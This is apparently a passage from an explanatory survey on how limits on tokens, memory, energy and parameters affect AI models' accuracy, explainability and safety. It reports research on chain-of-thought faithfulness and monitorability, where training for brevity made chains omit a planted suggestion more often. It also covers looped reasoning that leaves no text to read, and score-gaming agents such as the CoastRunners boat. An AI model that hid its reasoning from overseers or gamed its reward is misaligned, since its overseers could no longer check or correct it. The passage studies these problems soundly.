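Lee and colleagues propose that each problem has a "token complexity", a number of tokens below which a given model fails and above which it succeeds. On one problem, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was wrong whenever it wrote fewer than about 53 tokens and right, with two exceptions, whenever it wrote more. Across five models and three sets of problems, the best threshold for each problem matched 90% to 97% of the results. But the researchers chose each threshold after seeing those results, and a threshold automatically fits any problem that a model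 always solves or never solves.

If the thresholds are real, they determine the best possible trade between tokens and accuracy. Suppose three problems need 10, 50 and 200 tokens. An agent that writes the same amount for each needs 600 tokens to solve them all, while one that matches each threshold needs 260. An agent with only 60 tokens should solve the first two and skip the third. By this reasoning, GPT-4o could have reached its highest accuracy with an average of 121 tokens per problem, about a fifth of what it used when thinking step by step.

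Lee and colleagues took this idea from rate-distortion theory, but the connection is only an analogy. Rate-distortion theory and the token bound both give the best accuracy possible with a limited budget. But the token bound comes from packing problems into a token budget and doesn't involve mutual information. Tokens also don't carry a fixed number of bits, because the more predictable a token is, the less information it carries.

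Another way to find the shortest sufficient chain is to cut a long one. In *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026) took 1,880 chains that had led four reasoning models to correct answers, cut each one after its first step, its second and so on, and made the model answer immediately. On average, the models could answer correctly with 61% to 93% of the steps missing, depending on the model and the set of problems. Even on the hardest problems, the figure was between 46% and 85%.

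These percentages probably overstate the waste. The researchers knew the right answer and looked only at chains that reached it. A model that has finished its first step has no correct answer to compare its own with, and the checking that changes nothing in these chains may correct mistakes in others. As with Russell and Wefald's value of computation, a step can be worth taking because it might change the answer, even if it usually doesn't.

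### Do models reason longer where it helps?

Language models match the length of their reasoning to what a problem requires to some extent. In Zhai and colleagues' study, DeepSeek-R1 needed an average of 1.6 steps for the easiest problems and 19 for the hardest, and the share of its steps that were unnecessary fell from 72% to 59%. Lee and colleagues compared the length of GPT-4o's answers with the estimated minimum length needed for each problem. Under the "no proper grammar" instruction, the rank correlation was 0.54, where 1 would mean that the two always rise together. It was no higher, at 0.51, when the model was asked to estimate the necessary length first. GPT-4o also wrote long chains of reasoning for problems that it could solve without any.

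Lee and colleagues first asked for a bare answer and requested a chain of thought only if a perfect answer-checker rejected it. The checker made a large difference, and this method came close to their theoretical bound. Outside of tests, however, there is often no such checker.

### When longer reasoning lowers accuracy

Long chains of thought often end in wrong answers. When Zhai and colleagues sorted DeepSeek-R1's answers by length, 93% were right in the third and fourth tenths but only 44% in the longest tenth. Length may not cause the errors, because the model writes longer answers to hard problems and also gets those problems wrong more often.

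In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) tested the effect more directly by requesting different amounts of reasoning on the same questions. In one task, they told the model that it had, for example, an apple and an orange, added irrelevant probabilities or computer code, and asked how many fruits it had. The answer was always two. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right without reasoning, but long reasoning lowered its accuracy to between 85% and 90% with the probabilities and to about 80% with the code. With longer reasoning, the accuracy of OpenAI's o3 held steady with the probabilities and improved with the code. Longer reasoning did not cause similar drops in accuracy on standard arithmetic tests.

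The researchers also let each model choose its own length, collected five answers per question, and compared the short answers with the long ones. With five distractors, DeepSeek-R1 was right 70% of the time in its shortest answers and 30% in its longest, yet asking it to reason more had made little difference. A model may write more because it has already gone wrong, so the tests with requested lengths are better evidence that reasoning itself does harm.

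On a rate-distortion curve, accuracy never falls as the budget grows, because an agent can always ignore resources it does not need. A model that becomes less accurate with more reasoning is therefore below its best curve, and a bounded-optimal program would stop sooner. *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?* (2026) predicts that each problem has a best reasoning length, which is shorter for more capable models. These experiments show that longer reasoning can reduce accuracy, but not how often it does so in current models, because Anthropic and OpenAI have released several newer ones since.

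### Rewarding short answers

Developers commonly train reasoning models by letting them attempt problems and rewarding correct answers. If the reward ignores length, stopping sooner earns nothing extra. Suppose each step has an even chance of finding the one idea that solves a problem, and the model cannot tell whether it has found it. After *n* steps its chance of being right is 1 − (½)ⁿ. The fifth step adds 3 percentage points and the tenth adds a tenth of a point, so one more step always helps a little. Zhai and colleagues prove a general version of this, in which no policy with a finite average length is optimal. Their result requires that the model cannot recognise when it has done enough, because a model that could would lose no accuracy by stopping there.

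With a penalty of 0.05 per step, the model in this example should stop after four steps, when it is right 94% of the time. But if each step had only a 4% chance of finding the idea, it should not take even the first. A flat penalty can therefore make a model give up on hard problems.

A model can also lose accuracy in training if the penalty for each token is too high. In an experiment in *Selective Latent Thinking* (2026), the small model Llama-3.2-1B received 1 point for a right answer and lost 0.005 for each token. After 50 training steps, its average answer to a school word problem had shrunk from 78 tokens to 29, and its accuracy had fallen from 53.9% to 35.6%. Its average reward still rose, from about 0.15 to 0.21 points per answer.

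Some methods set a target length instead. *ExpThink* (2026) reports a training run in which the average answer stayed above 6,000 tokens, while the shortest correct answer found so far for each problem fell to an average of about 1,000. The average of these shortest answers can only fall as the model makes more attempts. *SmartThinker* (2026) warns that the shortest correct answer may be a lucky exception, and that training a model towards it can lower accuracy.

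Massoli, Kuzmin and Behboodi (2026) connect length penalties to information theory in *Reasoning as Compression*. Their objective rewards the information that a reasoning chain provides about the answer and penalises the information it carries about the question. They estimate the penalty using a default distribution over texts, where a token of probability *q* adds log₂(1/*q*) bits. If the default gives all tokens in a vocabulary of 150,000 the same probability, each one adds about 17 bits, and the result is an ordinary length penalty. They instead use another language model as the default, so predictable tokens add less to the penalty than surprising ones.

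The table shows their results for DeepScaleR-1.5B, a small reasoning model, averaged over five sets of mathematics problems.

| Training | Accuracy | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 44.8% | 6,747 |
| Penalty for missing a target length | 39.7% | 2,334 |
| Penalty for surprising tokens, 1.5-billion-parameter default | 46.3% | 5,101 |
| Penalty for surprising tokens, 7-billion-parameter default | 44.7% | 3,370 |

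The second row used a much shorter chain, so it is not fairly comparable to the others. In a separate test at matched lengths, the penalty for surprising tokens gave 3.9 points more accuracy than a flat penalty on this model, and 1.6 points more on another.

This is the closest match between the theory and current practice, although it is not exact. The free-energy rule does not penalize an agent that follows its default, but Massoli and colleagues' reward would penalize a model even if it wrote exactly as the default model does, because most text contains some surprising tokens. Their full formula includes an entropy term that cancels this penalty, but the reward omits that term.

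### Fewer parameters, or fewer bits for each

Developers often store each parameter as a 16-bit number. Quantization rounds these numbers to a coarser scale. With 4 bits, each number can take only 16 values. This shrinks Qwen3-32B, which has 32 billion parameters, from 61 gigabytes to 18.

A model also keeps a cache of numbers for every token it has read or written, so that it does not have to reprocess the whole text at each step. For a long chain of reasoning, this cache can take up more memory than the model's parameters. In the 4-bit version of Qwen3-4B, the parameters take up 2.5 gigabytes and the cache for a 30,000-token chain takes up 4.1 gigabytes.

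In *Not All Bits Are Equal*, Kim, Ewer and colleagues (2025) looked for the best way to divide a fixed amount of memory between a model's parameters and its reasoning. On AIME problems from 2025, small models gained more from extra parameters than from longer reasoning. With about 2.6 gigabytes in total, a model with 1.7 billion parameters and 6,000 tokens of reasoning beat one with 0.6 billion parameters and 18,000 tokens. With about 3.9 gigabytes, a model with 4 billion parameters and 10,000 tokens beat one with 1.7 billion parameters and 18,000 tokens. Once the parameters took up more than about 4.2 gigabytes, longer reasoning became the better use of memory until accuracy levelled off.

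The best number of bits per parameter depended on the task. Of two models that each needed about 9 gigabytes, one with 8 billion parameters stored at 8 bits each did better at mathematics than one with 14 billion stored at 4 bits each. On science questions that require a lot of knowledge, 4 bits per parameter was usually best. Kim and colleagues suggest that calculation depends on precise parameters and knowledge on having many of them, but they did not test this explanation.

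Lower precision can also lengthen a model's reasoning. *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026) reports that rounding only the parameters to 4 bits did little harm, but one model rounded to 3 bits wrote reasoning chains 32% longer than at full precision. Saving memory on the parameters can therefore require more computation and a larger cache. According to *Quantization Inflates Reasoning* (2026), rounding also lowers accuracy more on reasoning tasks than on general ones, especially in small models.

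### Keeping less of the past

A model can shrink its cache by dropping some tokens or by storing all of them less precisely. Li (2026) found in *Spend Bytes on Breadth* that keeping more tokens at low precision beat dropping tokens alone in 17 of 18 settings. With the smallest cache, dropping tokens made Qwen3-8B hit the length limit on 91% of its AIME attempts, compared with 40% for the low-precision method. But Kim and colleagues had found that dropping tokens worked better in small models, so the best choice seems to depend on the model and the exact method.

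Li also tested a method that uses rate-distortion theory to divide the memory. It needed 27% more memory over a run than Li's own method and was 1 point less accurate, though the difference in accuracy could be chance. Errors in the compressed cache did not reliably predict which precision would give the best answers, so minimising those errors does not necessarily minimise wrong answers.

The problem grows when a model acts as an agent over many steps, because it has to reread a record of everything it has done and seen. *AgentOCR* (Feng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) turns this record into an image. Each image token can hold more writing than a text token, so the agent has fewer tokens to process. The table compares agents with 7 billion parameters after training.

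| Task | Success with text | Success with pictures | Tokens per step with text | Tokens per step with pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated household chores | 81.8% | 81.2% | 950 | 430 |
| Answering questions with a search engine | 41.9% | 40.1% | 730 | 360 |

Shrinking the picture to half its area raised the saving to about 67% of tokens. The agent then kept 87% of the text agent's success rate at household chores but only 67% at search. A rough record may be enough to show which cupboards an agent has already opened, but the agent can't use a search result if it can't read the name in it. As in policy compression, the loss depends on whether the missing details matter for the next action.

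Feng and colleagues also let a smaller agent choose how far to shrink each picture, and gave it a bonus for smaller pictures whenever it completed the task. When they applied the bonus in every round of training, the agent shrank the pictures to about a fifth of their area and its success rate at household chores fell to 45.3%. When they applied it in every fifth round, the agent succeeded 78.2% of the time, about the same as without compression, and used 17% fewer image tokens.

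### Energy per answer

*Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026) reports measurements of the energy a whole server used to answer mathematics problems with the model's thinking mode on and off.

| Problems | Thinking mode | Tokens per problem | Energy per problem (kilojoules) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | on | 10,506 | 313.2 |
| AIME | off | 5,991 | 178.2 |
| MATH-500 (competition problems) | on | 1,800 | 53.6 |
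| MATH-500 (competition problems) | off | 1,488 | 44.2 |

The energy per token was almost the same in every case, at about 30 joules, so the extra energy came from the extra text. Thirty joules is about 10^22 times the Landauer bound for one bit. On AIME, thinking mode added 135 kilojoules per problem, or about 1.1 cents of electricity at €0.30 per kilowatt-hour. If a right answer is worth €1, thinking mode covers its extra electricity cost once it raises the chance of a right answer by just over one percentage point.

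The energy a model uses per token depends partly on how many requests the hardware handles at once. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), a graphics processor used 43 to 47 times less energy per token when it handled 64 requests at once than when it handled one. *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling* (2025) notes that published figures for the energy of a single query differ by more than a factor of ten, partly because tests on lightly loaded machines overstate what large services use.

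Longer reasoning chains can also use more energy per token, because the model has more earlier text to process for each new token. *The SIMPLE Law for Energy Cost of LLM Inference* estimates, using a formula rather than direct measurement, that nearly doubling Qwen3-1.7B's reasoning budget from 2,048 to 4,063 tokens multiplies its energy use by 3.3. Accuracy rose by a factor of 4.7, so the model still gave more correct answers per joule. In some tests in *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026), however, a limit of 64 reasoning tokens gave the most correct answers per joule.

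Maximising right answers per joule, rather than utility minus cost, can favour too little reasoning. Suppose a model is right 40% of the time using 1 kilojoule per answer and 80% of the time using 10 kilojoules. Using 1 kilojoule gives five times as many right answers per kilojoule. But if a right answer is worth €1, the other nine kilojoules add 40 cents of value on average for less than a tenth of a cent of electricity.

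## Does trading accuracy for resources make reasoning harder to explain?

An explanation of an agent is a short account that lets an observer predict what the agent will do in new cases. A full record of the agent's past choices is not an explanation, because it is long and covers only old cases. The observer must also be able to use the account. "It always plays a move that leads to the best result it can force" completely describes a perfect chess player, but nobody can use it to predict the next move, because nobody can work out which move leads to that result.

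Researchers can judge an explanation by how much it helps an observer predict an agent's answers. If the observer predicts 70% of the answers correctly without the explanation and 76% with it, the explanation has closed 20% of the gap to perfect prediction (6 of 30 percentage points). *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) applied this test to language models that explained their own answers, using other models as observers. The explanations closed between 11.0% and 36.5% of the gap.

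Some agents have no short exact explanation. Suppose two robots each brake in 256 of 1,024 situations. One brakes whenever an obstacle is within ten metres, so a single sentence explains it exactly. The other brakes in 256 situations that have no pattern, so an exact explanation must list them, which takes about 826 bits. In *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, Yampolskiy (2019) generalises from this kind of case. No method can compress every string of bits, because there are fewer short strings than long ones. He concludes that for some decisions of an advanced AI, no explanation can be both exact and simple enough to understand. In his example, a lender's neural network weighs a hundred facts about each applicant. An explanation that lists all hundred with their weights is too complex to understand, and one that lists only the top two is inaccurate.

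The counting argument shows that most conceivable patterns of behaviour have no short account, but useful behaviour usually has regularities. An inexact account can also predict well. If two facts determine the outcome of 95% of loan applications, naming those facts explains the lender's decisions well. Nor does the argument show that limited resources make behaviour harder to explain, since an agent that runs on a small program has a shorter exact description than one that needs a large program.

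### Goals and limits look alike

Suppose a limited agent pulls one of two levers 88% of the time. It may value that lever's reward at €1 and have β = 2, or value it at €2 and have β = 1. Both produce the same choice rate because the choice formula depends only on utility multiplied by β. The agent may also have no preference, just a habit of pulling that lever 88% of the time. An observer could not distinguish these explanations even after a million pulls. If the observer knew that the agent had no limits, each pull would show that it liked the chosen lever at least as much as the other.

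New cases can show how the agents differ. The table shows how often each agent would pull its usual lever if the observer added €1 to the other lever's reward or swapped the two rewards, assuming that each euro adds one unit of utility.

| Agent | Original levers | €1 added to the other lever | Rewards swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values the reward at €1, β = 2 | 88% | 50% | 12% |
| Values the reward at €2, β = 1 | 88% | 73% | 12% |
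| Habit, no preference | 88% | 88% | 88% |

These tests work only because the observer assumes that the agent follows the choice formula. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that without some such assumption, no number of tests is enough. The paper splits an agent into a reward function, which represents the agent's goals, and a planner, which turns any reward function into a policy, a rule for how to act in every situation. Even an observer who knows the agent's exact policy can't infer the reward function from it alone, because any reward function can be paired with a planner that ignores rewards and always produces that policy.

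A natural response is to prefer the simplest pair that fits. But three very simple pairs fit every agent:

- Every action has a reward of zero, and the planner follows the observed policy regardless.
- Whatever the agent does has a reward of 1, and the planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward.
- Whatever the agent does has a reward of −1, and the planner picks the action with the lowest immediate reward.

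Each of these pairs takes little more description than the policy itself. No pair that fits can be much simpler, because it must contain enough information to produce the policy. Simplicity also doesn't settle whether an agent wants something or wants to avoid it, because reversing the signs of both the goal and the planner leaves behaviour unchanged and adds almost nothing to the description. With the levers, a utility of −1 and a β of −2 give the same 88% as a utility of 1 and a β of 2, so an agent that usually pulls the lever it wants looks the same as one that usually pulls the lever it wants to avoid.

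Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture, on informal evidence, that the account a sensible person would give of human behaviour is more complex than these three. For instance, irrelevant numbers affect the price people will pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of human mistakes would need many such details.

The theorem is about finding an agent's goals, which is harder than predicting its behaviour. An observer who knows the whole policy can already predict every choice. All the pairs produce those same choices, but they imply different behaviour if the agent's limits change. Doubling β would make the first agent in the table pull its usual lever 98% of the time, while the agent with a habit would stay at 88%. Goals therefore matter most for predicting an agent that is about to get more time or better hardware, as AI models often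 do.

Practical methods get around the theorem by adding assumptions. One common assumption is that people follow the exponential choice formula. According to Armstrong and Mindermann, this fits several sets of data better than perfect rationality, but it fails when people repeat the same mistake, because the mistake then looks like a preference. Owain Evans and colleagues instead modelled specific biases, such as short-sighted planning, and inferred them together with the person's preferences. Another approach treats mistakes as the result of making the best use of limited computation. Armstrong and Mindermann consider this extremely difficult in practice, and object that it assumes human goals are roughly the same as evolution's. They propose stating openly which goals and mistakes are plausible. People often agree about when someone else is being irrational, so they must already share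 such assumptions.

An observer can also collect other data, such as response times and brain recordings, which help a little with people. An observer of an AI model can change the resource limit directly. Qwen3-1.7B solved far more competition problems when it had a larger reasoning budget, so a shortage of tokens explains many of its failures better than indifference to right answers does. Strictly, the theorem still applies, because the token budget is one more feature of the situation. But the observer only has to make the mild assumption that extra resources bring an agent closer to its goal.

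An observer who knows an agent's limit can use its mistakes to infer how strongly it prefers one option to another. At β = 2, an agent chooses the better option 88% of the time if it is better by one unit and 98% of the time if it is better by two. A perfect agent would choose the better option every time in both cases, so its choices would not show how strong the preference was.

### Storing five features in two dimensions

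Having a limited number of neurons can make an AI model hard to interpret, even for people who can look inside it. At each layer, a neural network represents its input as a list of numbers, one for each neuron. Researchers try to break this list down into features, such as "this text is in French". In the simplest picture, each feature is a direction in the space of possible lists. If a layer represents more features than it has neurons, which is known as superposition, their directions cannot all be at right angles, so the features interfere with one another.

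*Math for AI safety* (2026) gives an example of a network that represents five features in two dimensions, with their directions spaced 72° apart like the corners of a regular pentagon. An observer reads a feature by measuring how far the network's state extends in that feature's direction. If features 1 and 2 are both active, the reading for feature 1 is 1.31 instead of 1, because feature 2 adds cos 72°, or about 0.31. The rest of this table is calculated the same way.

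| Active features | Reading of 1 | Reading of 2 | Reading of 3 | Reading of 4 | Reading of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.31 | 1.31 | −0.50 | −1.62 | −0.50 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

An observer who treats any reading above 0.5 as an active feature gets the first two rows right. In the last row, the observer reports feature 2, which is inactive, and misses both active features.

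The network can tolerate such errors if features are rarely active together. If each of the five is independently active on 1% of inputs, two or more are active together on about one input in a thousand, compared with 47% of inputs if each is active on 30%. Superposition is another way to trade accuracy for a resource, since the network stores five features instead of two but occasionally mixes them up.

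Looking at single neurons is even less helpful. If feature 1 points along the first neuron, that neuron's responses to the five features, each active alone, are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. Because it responds to all five features, no single label describes it.

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) recounts how Elhage and colleagues showed in 2022 that small artificial networks store features this way, which led other researchers to look for ways to separate the features. A common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite each list of numbers as a sum of a few directions chosen from a much longer list. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that many of the features recovered so far are much easier to interpret than single neurons, and that some affect the model's behaviour.

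The problem is only partly solved. *Provably Extracting the Features from a General Superposition* (2025) describes superposition as an important, possibly fundamental, obstacle to extracting features. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) notes that some meaningful features have a more complicated shape than a single direction. Even a complete list of features would not explain how the network computes one from another. *Superposition in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) points out that overlap between features also makes these steps harder to reconstruct, and *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) treats storing features and computing new ones as separate problems.

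Superposition is not inevitable. *Understanding AI from the Inside* attributes it to network designs that allow it, and describes attempts to build networks whose features are easier to read. But in the pentagon example, a network that kept its features at right angles would have room for only two of the five. Keeping all five readable requires a wider network, so saving space makes this kind of explanation harder.

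### Shorter chains of thought

A language model's chain of thought is the easiest part of it to read without specialist tools. A chain is legible if a reader can follow it and faithful if it reflects how the model reaches its answers, but a legible chain is not always faithful.

*Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) tested the legibility of 84,396 reasoning chains from 12 open models. The researchers gave the opening part of each chain to two much weaker models and measured how often these reached the right answer. More accurate models tended to write less helpful chains, with a correlation of −0.39 between accuracy and helpfulness. GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate model, at 81%, but came 11th for helpfulness. The correlation was still −0.37 after the researchers accounted for chain length, so length was not the main reason.

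Some short chains were unhelpful too. Magistral-Small wrote some of the shortest and ranked last for helpfulness. Gemma-3-12B averaged 686 tokens and ranked seventh, while OpenReasoning-32B averaged 5,716 and ranked second. The overall pattern had exceptions. Kimi-K2-Thinking, for example, was among the most accurate models and also wrote the most helpful chains. A chain that helps a weaker model solve a problem does not necessarily help anyone predict what the stronger model will do. The test also compared different models, so it cannot show what happens when a developer shortens the chains of one model.

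Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, filled both gaps. They used three methods to train three small reasoning models to write less. One cut off every answer at a fixed length, another specified a length and penalised any departure from it, and the third rewarded correct answers that were shorter than the model's other attempts at the same problem. The models then made decisions such as predicting from a medical record whether a patient had diabetes. Other language models read one decision and its chain of thought, and predicted the model's decision in a similar case.

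The chains closed a significantly smaller share of the gap in 11 of 15 settings. The table shows three results, including one of the exceptions.

| Model | Method | Reduction in length | Gap closed before | Gap closed after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo3-7B | Target length | about 70% | 38.4% | about 21% |
| Qwen3-4B | Shorter than other attempts | 75% | 32.7% | 23.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | Shorter than other attempts | 65% | 29.8% | 33.1% |

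The main cause was that the trained models gave less consistent answers. If a model answers "yes" to a question 60% of the time, nobody can correctly predict its answer more than 60% of the time, even after reading its chain. Across the 15 settings, changes in faithfulness correlated more strongly with changes in consistency (0.87) than with changes in length (0.46). Before training, Olmo3-7B predicted diabetes for every patient with a diabetic glucose level and for only 1% of the others. After training with one target length, it predicted diabetes for 91% of the first group, about half of those with slightly raised glucose and a quarter of those with normal glucose. Its chains still listed glucose as the main factor, but its answers followed glucose less reliably. The chains' share of the gap on this task fell from 76.7% to 11.8%.

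An observer could still have explained this model by giving the probability of each answer. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that tests of faithfulness should allow for this kind of variation instead of relying on a single run.

The chains themselves sometimes got worse too. When the model's answer changed, which is when an observer most needs an explanation, reading the chain lowered observers' accuracy by 2 to 3 points before training. After training, it lowered their accuracy by a further 3 to 8 points in 10 of the 15 settings.

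Lewis-Lim and colleagues also checked whether a reader could see what had influenced an answer. They added misleading sentences to medical questions, such as a claim that most colleagues favoured a particular wrong answer. When Qwen3-8B gave the suggested answer, its chain did not mention the suggestion 6% of the time before training and 40% of the time after training with the shortest target. But when models adapted their advice to a user's known opinions, even chains that were 70% shorter usually revealed the influence. Mentioning an influence can take only one sentence, so a shorter chain need not leave it out.

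The harm from shortening therefore depends on the method and the task. All three models were small and were trained for brevity only on mathematics, so the results may not carry over to large models that work on long tasks.

### Reasoning that never becomes text

A developer can also save tokens by letting a model reason without writing out its steps. *T^2MLR* (2026) describes a method in which the model feeds its last internal state back into itself instead of turning it into a token. A looped transformer sends its internal state through the same layers several times, which adds computation without adding parameters. In *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model* (2026), Kahn reports that OpenAI used loops in part of GPT-6 Astra, and mentions studies in which looped models matched ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computing power. The repeated passes leave no text to read.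 OpenAI's researchers said they had limited the loops to keep the model's reasoning legible. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that Astra's reasoning is less monitorable than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

Loops are a worry because ordinary language models have a limit that makes them easier to explain. Their layers pass information in only one direction, so a long series of dependent steps has to go through the text. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) measure how many dependent steps a model can take without writing. They count the longest series of operations between one readable token and the next in which each operation needs the result of the one before. Operations that can happen at the same time count as one step, so adding eight numbers takes three steps: four pairs, then two, then one.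 By this count, the depth is at most 4,490 for the Gemma 3 model with 1 billion parameters and 11,662 for the one with 27 billion. If a task needs more dependent steps than that, the model has to write down some of its reasoning.

Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give an approximate formula for the depth of a standard transformer, using a slightly different definition:

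$$\text{depth} \approx L\,(4\lceil\log_2 d\rceil + \lceil\log_2 S\rceil + 17)$$

Here *L* is the number of layers, *d* the number of dimensions in each, and *S* the length of the text in tokens. The brackets mean rounding up. A model with 60 layers, 4,096 dimensions and a text of 131,072 tokens has a depth of 60 × (48 + 17 + 17) = 4,920. Doubling the number of dimensions raises this by only 5%, to 5,160. Sending the original model's internal state through all its layers four times raises the depth to 19,680, and a thousand steps of reasoning without text would raise it to almost 5 million. No open model that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000, and the depth of open models has grown slowly. Making ordinary transformers larger therefore does little to hide their reasoning.

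Limited depth does not guarantee a good explanation. A few thousand dependent operations may be enough for a lot of reasoning, though nobody knows exactly how much. A model that has to write out its reasoning may also write it unclearly. Sheffield and colleagues count a chain of thought as text even if training has made it hard to understand, so that developers can calculate the depth before they train a model. A low depth only ensures that long reasoning has to pass through a place where someone can look for it.

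### Simple rules and few distinctions

Saving effort can also make an agent's decisions simpler to describe. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi review the argument that heuristics, such as counting points for and against or playing Tetris by simple rules, could make AI easier to explain. They cite conditions under which simple rules are also accurate, such as when the most important feature outweighs all the others combined.

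Suppose a flat is worth 4 points more if it is light, 2 if it is quiet and 1 if it has a balcony. A buyer can choose the lighter flat, or the quieter one if both are equally light, and use the balcony to break any remaining tie. Since 4 is more than 2 + 1, this rule always picks the flat with more points. If the features were worth 4, 3 and 2 instead, the rule would be wrong for only one of the 28 possible pairs of different flats, where it would pick a light flat with no other advantage over a dark one that is quiet and has a balcony. The buyer would lose one point on that pair, but an observer who knew the rule could still predict every choice.

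The house seller's fixed aspiration level is just as easy to state, whereas the best acceptance prices change daily and depend on the offers the seller expects. Yampolskiy warns that an AI restricted to decisions it can explain would make worse ones, but in these examples the loss is small or zero. But an agent that switches between many heuristics is harder to explain, because the observer also needs to know which one it will use and when.

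Low policy complexity can make an agent easier to predict, because the agent distinguishes between fewer situations. For example, an agent might ignore a lamp because it is nearly always red. But a policy with low complexity can still take a long time to describe. The two braking robots have the same policy complexity, although one robot's policy fits in a single sentence and the other's needs a list.

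An agent with partial information can be less predictable than one with none or one with full information. With the lamp that is red 80% of the time, an agent with β = 2 responds to only some of the green flashes. An observer who knows its policy exactly and sees the lamp can predict only 89% of its pulls, but could predict every pull of an agent that always ignored the lamp or always followed it.

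### Which limits help an observer?

Whether saving resources makes an agent harder to explain depends on which resource it saves. An agent is easier to explain when it uses a few fixed rules, or when it can do little computation without writing it down. Representing many features in a small network makes it harder to explain, as does any limit that makes its choices more random. Shortening its chain of thought often has the same effect, although some training methods avoid this.

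These effects can work against each other within one model. A developer who replaces text with hidden loops may keep the same accuracy with fewer resources, but removes the limit that kept long reasoning readable. Another developer could save a similar amount of resources by using a smaller model and letting it write more. The two models might be equally accurate, but an observer would have much more readable reasoning to examine in the second. Whether the less readable model is also more dangerous is a separate question.

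## Does keeping an agent close to a default policy make it safer?

A designer can limit an agent to protect against a goal that is wrong in some detail. Designers can rarely write down everything they care about, so they give the agent a score that roughly tracks what they want. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, lists agents that raised such a score without doing the job. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, one agent circled to hit the same boost repeatedly and never finished the race. Simulated creatures that evolved to walk fast grew large legs and fell over, because falling counted as speed.

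Considering more plans makes this worse. Suppose ten plans in a million have very high scores only because of a flaw in the scoring. An agent that draws 100 plans at random and takes the highest-scoring one picks a flawed plan about once in 1,000 decisions. An agent that inspects all million plans picks a flawed one every time. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being reliable once it becomes a target.

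### Quantilizers

In 2015 Jessica Taylor, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed an agent with a built-in limit on its search, which she called a quantilizer. As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains, it starts from a default policy that the designer trusts, such as the actions a person might take, weighted by how likely a person is to take them. It then works as follows:

1. Rank the actions by score.
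2. Keep the best fraction *q* of the default probability.
3. Choose at random among the actions that remain, in their default proportions.

Each action that remains has its default probability divided by *q*, apart from one at the cut-off that may get less. Every other action has probability zero. If *d(a)* is the default probability of an action and *p(a)* is the quantilizer's, then

$$p(a) \le \frac{d(a)}{q}$$

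With *q* = 0.01, a disaster that has one chance in a million under the default has at most one chance in ten thousand under the quantilizer. If actions cause harm that the score leaves out, the quantilizer's expected harm is also at most 1/*q* times the default's, and the designer does not need to know what the harm is. Taylor also proved that no other policy with this guarantee has a higher expected score. The best an agent can do is multiply the probability of the highest-scoring actions by the full 1/*q*, which leaves no probability for other actions.

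A quantilizer is close to Simon's satisficer, but its aspiration level is a top fraction of the options instead of a fixed score. A satisficer might build a machine that maximises the score, since the result would be satisfactory. A quantilizer is unlikely to do this if people rarely would. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilizing to picking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple. That apple is very likely safe, while an agent that optimised as hard as possible might choose only among bad apples.

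The best value of *q* depends on how much hidden harm the default does. Suppose default scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and hidden harm averages half a point.

| *q* | Average score | Largest possible hidden cost | Guaranteed result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (copies the default) | 50 | 0.5 | 49.5 |
| 0.1 | 95 | 5 | 90 |
| 0.01 | 99.5 | 50 | 49.5 |
| 0.001 | 99.95 | 500 | −400 |

Going from the top tenth to the top hundredth adds 4.5 points to the score but could add 45 points of hidden cost.

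This guarantee requires that the score never leaves out large benefits. Suppose half of the default actions have low scores and a hidden gain of 1,000, while the other half have high scores and a hidden loss of 1,000. Under the default, the hidden gains and losses average to zero, but a quantilizer with *q* = 0.5 picks only from the high-scoring half and loses 1,000 every time. Carey proves that if hidden gains and losses can be any size, only copying the default has a guarantee. In a companion post, *when to use quantilization*, he places fully general, autonomous tasks in this category because their side effects can be so far-reaching. He leaves open whether some narrower but still important tasks would suit a quantilizer.

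Carey also tested quantilizers that learned from recordings of people, on three tasks where the score differed from the designer's goal. A car had to get out of a valley but scored points for being further to the right. A hopping robot was meant to stay up and move but scored points for leaning forward. A pinball player could raise its score by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which the designer did not want. In all three tasks, quantilizers did better by the designer's standard than an agent that maximised the score, but they clearly beat plain imitation only in the hopping task, with *q* = 0.01, and did somewhat worse in the other two. Pinball was the only task that met the condition for the guarantee. Carey had only 380 pinball recordings, so the top hundredth was about four games, which is very little to learn from.

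### The penalty in language-model training

Language model developers commonly use a softer limit. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their preferences as a score. The developer then trains the language model to raise this score minus a penalty proportional to the model's relative entropy from a reference model, typically the same model before this stage. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025, since updated) reports that most implementations as of 2026 use this penalty.

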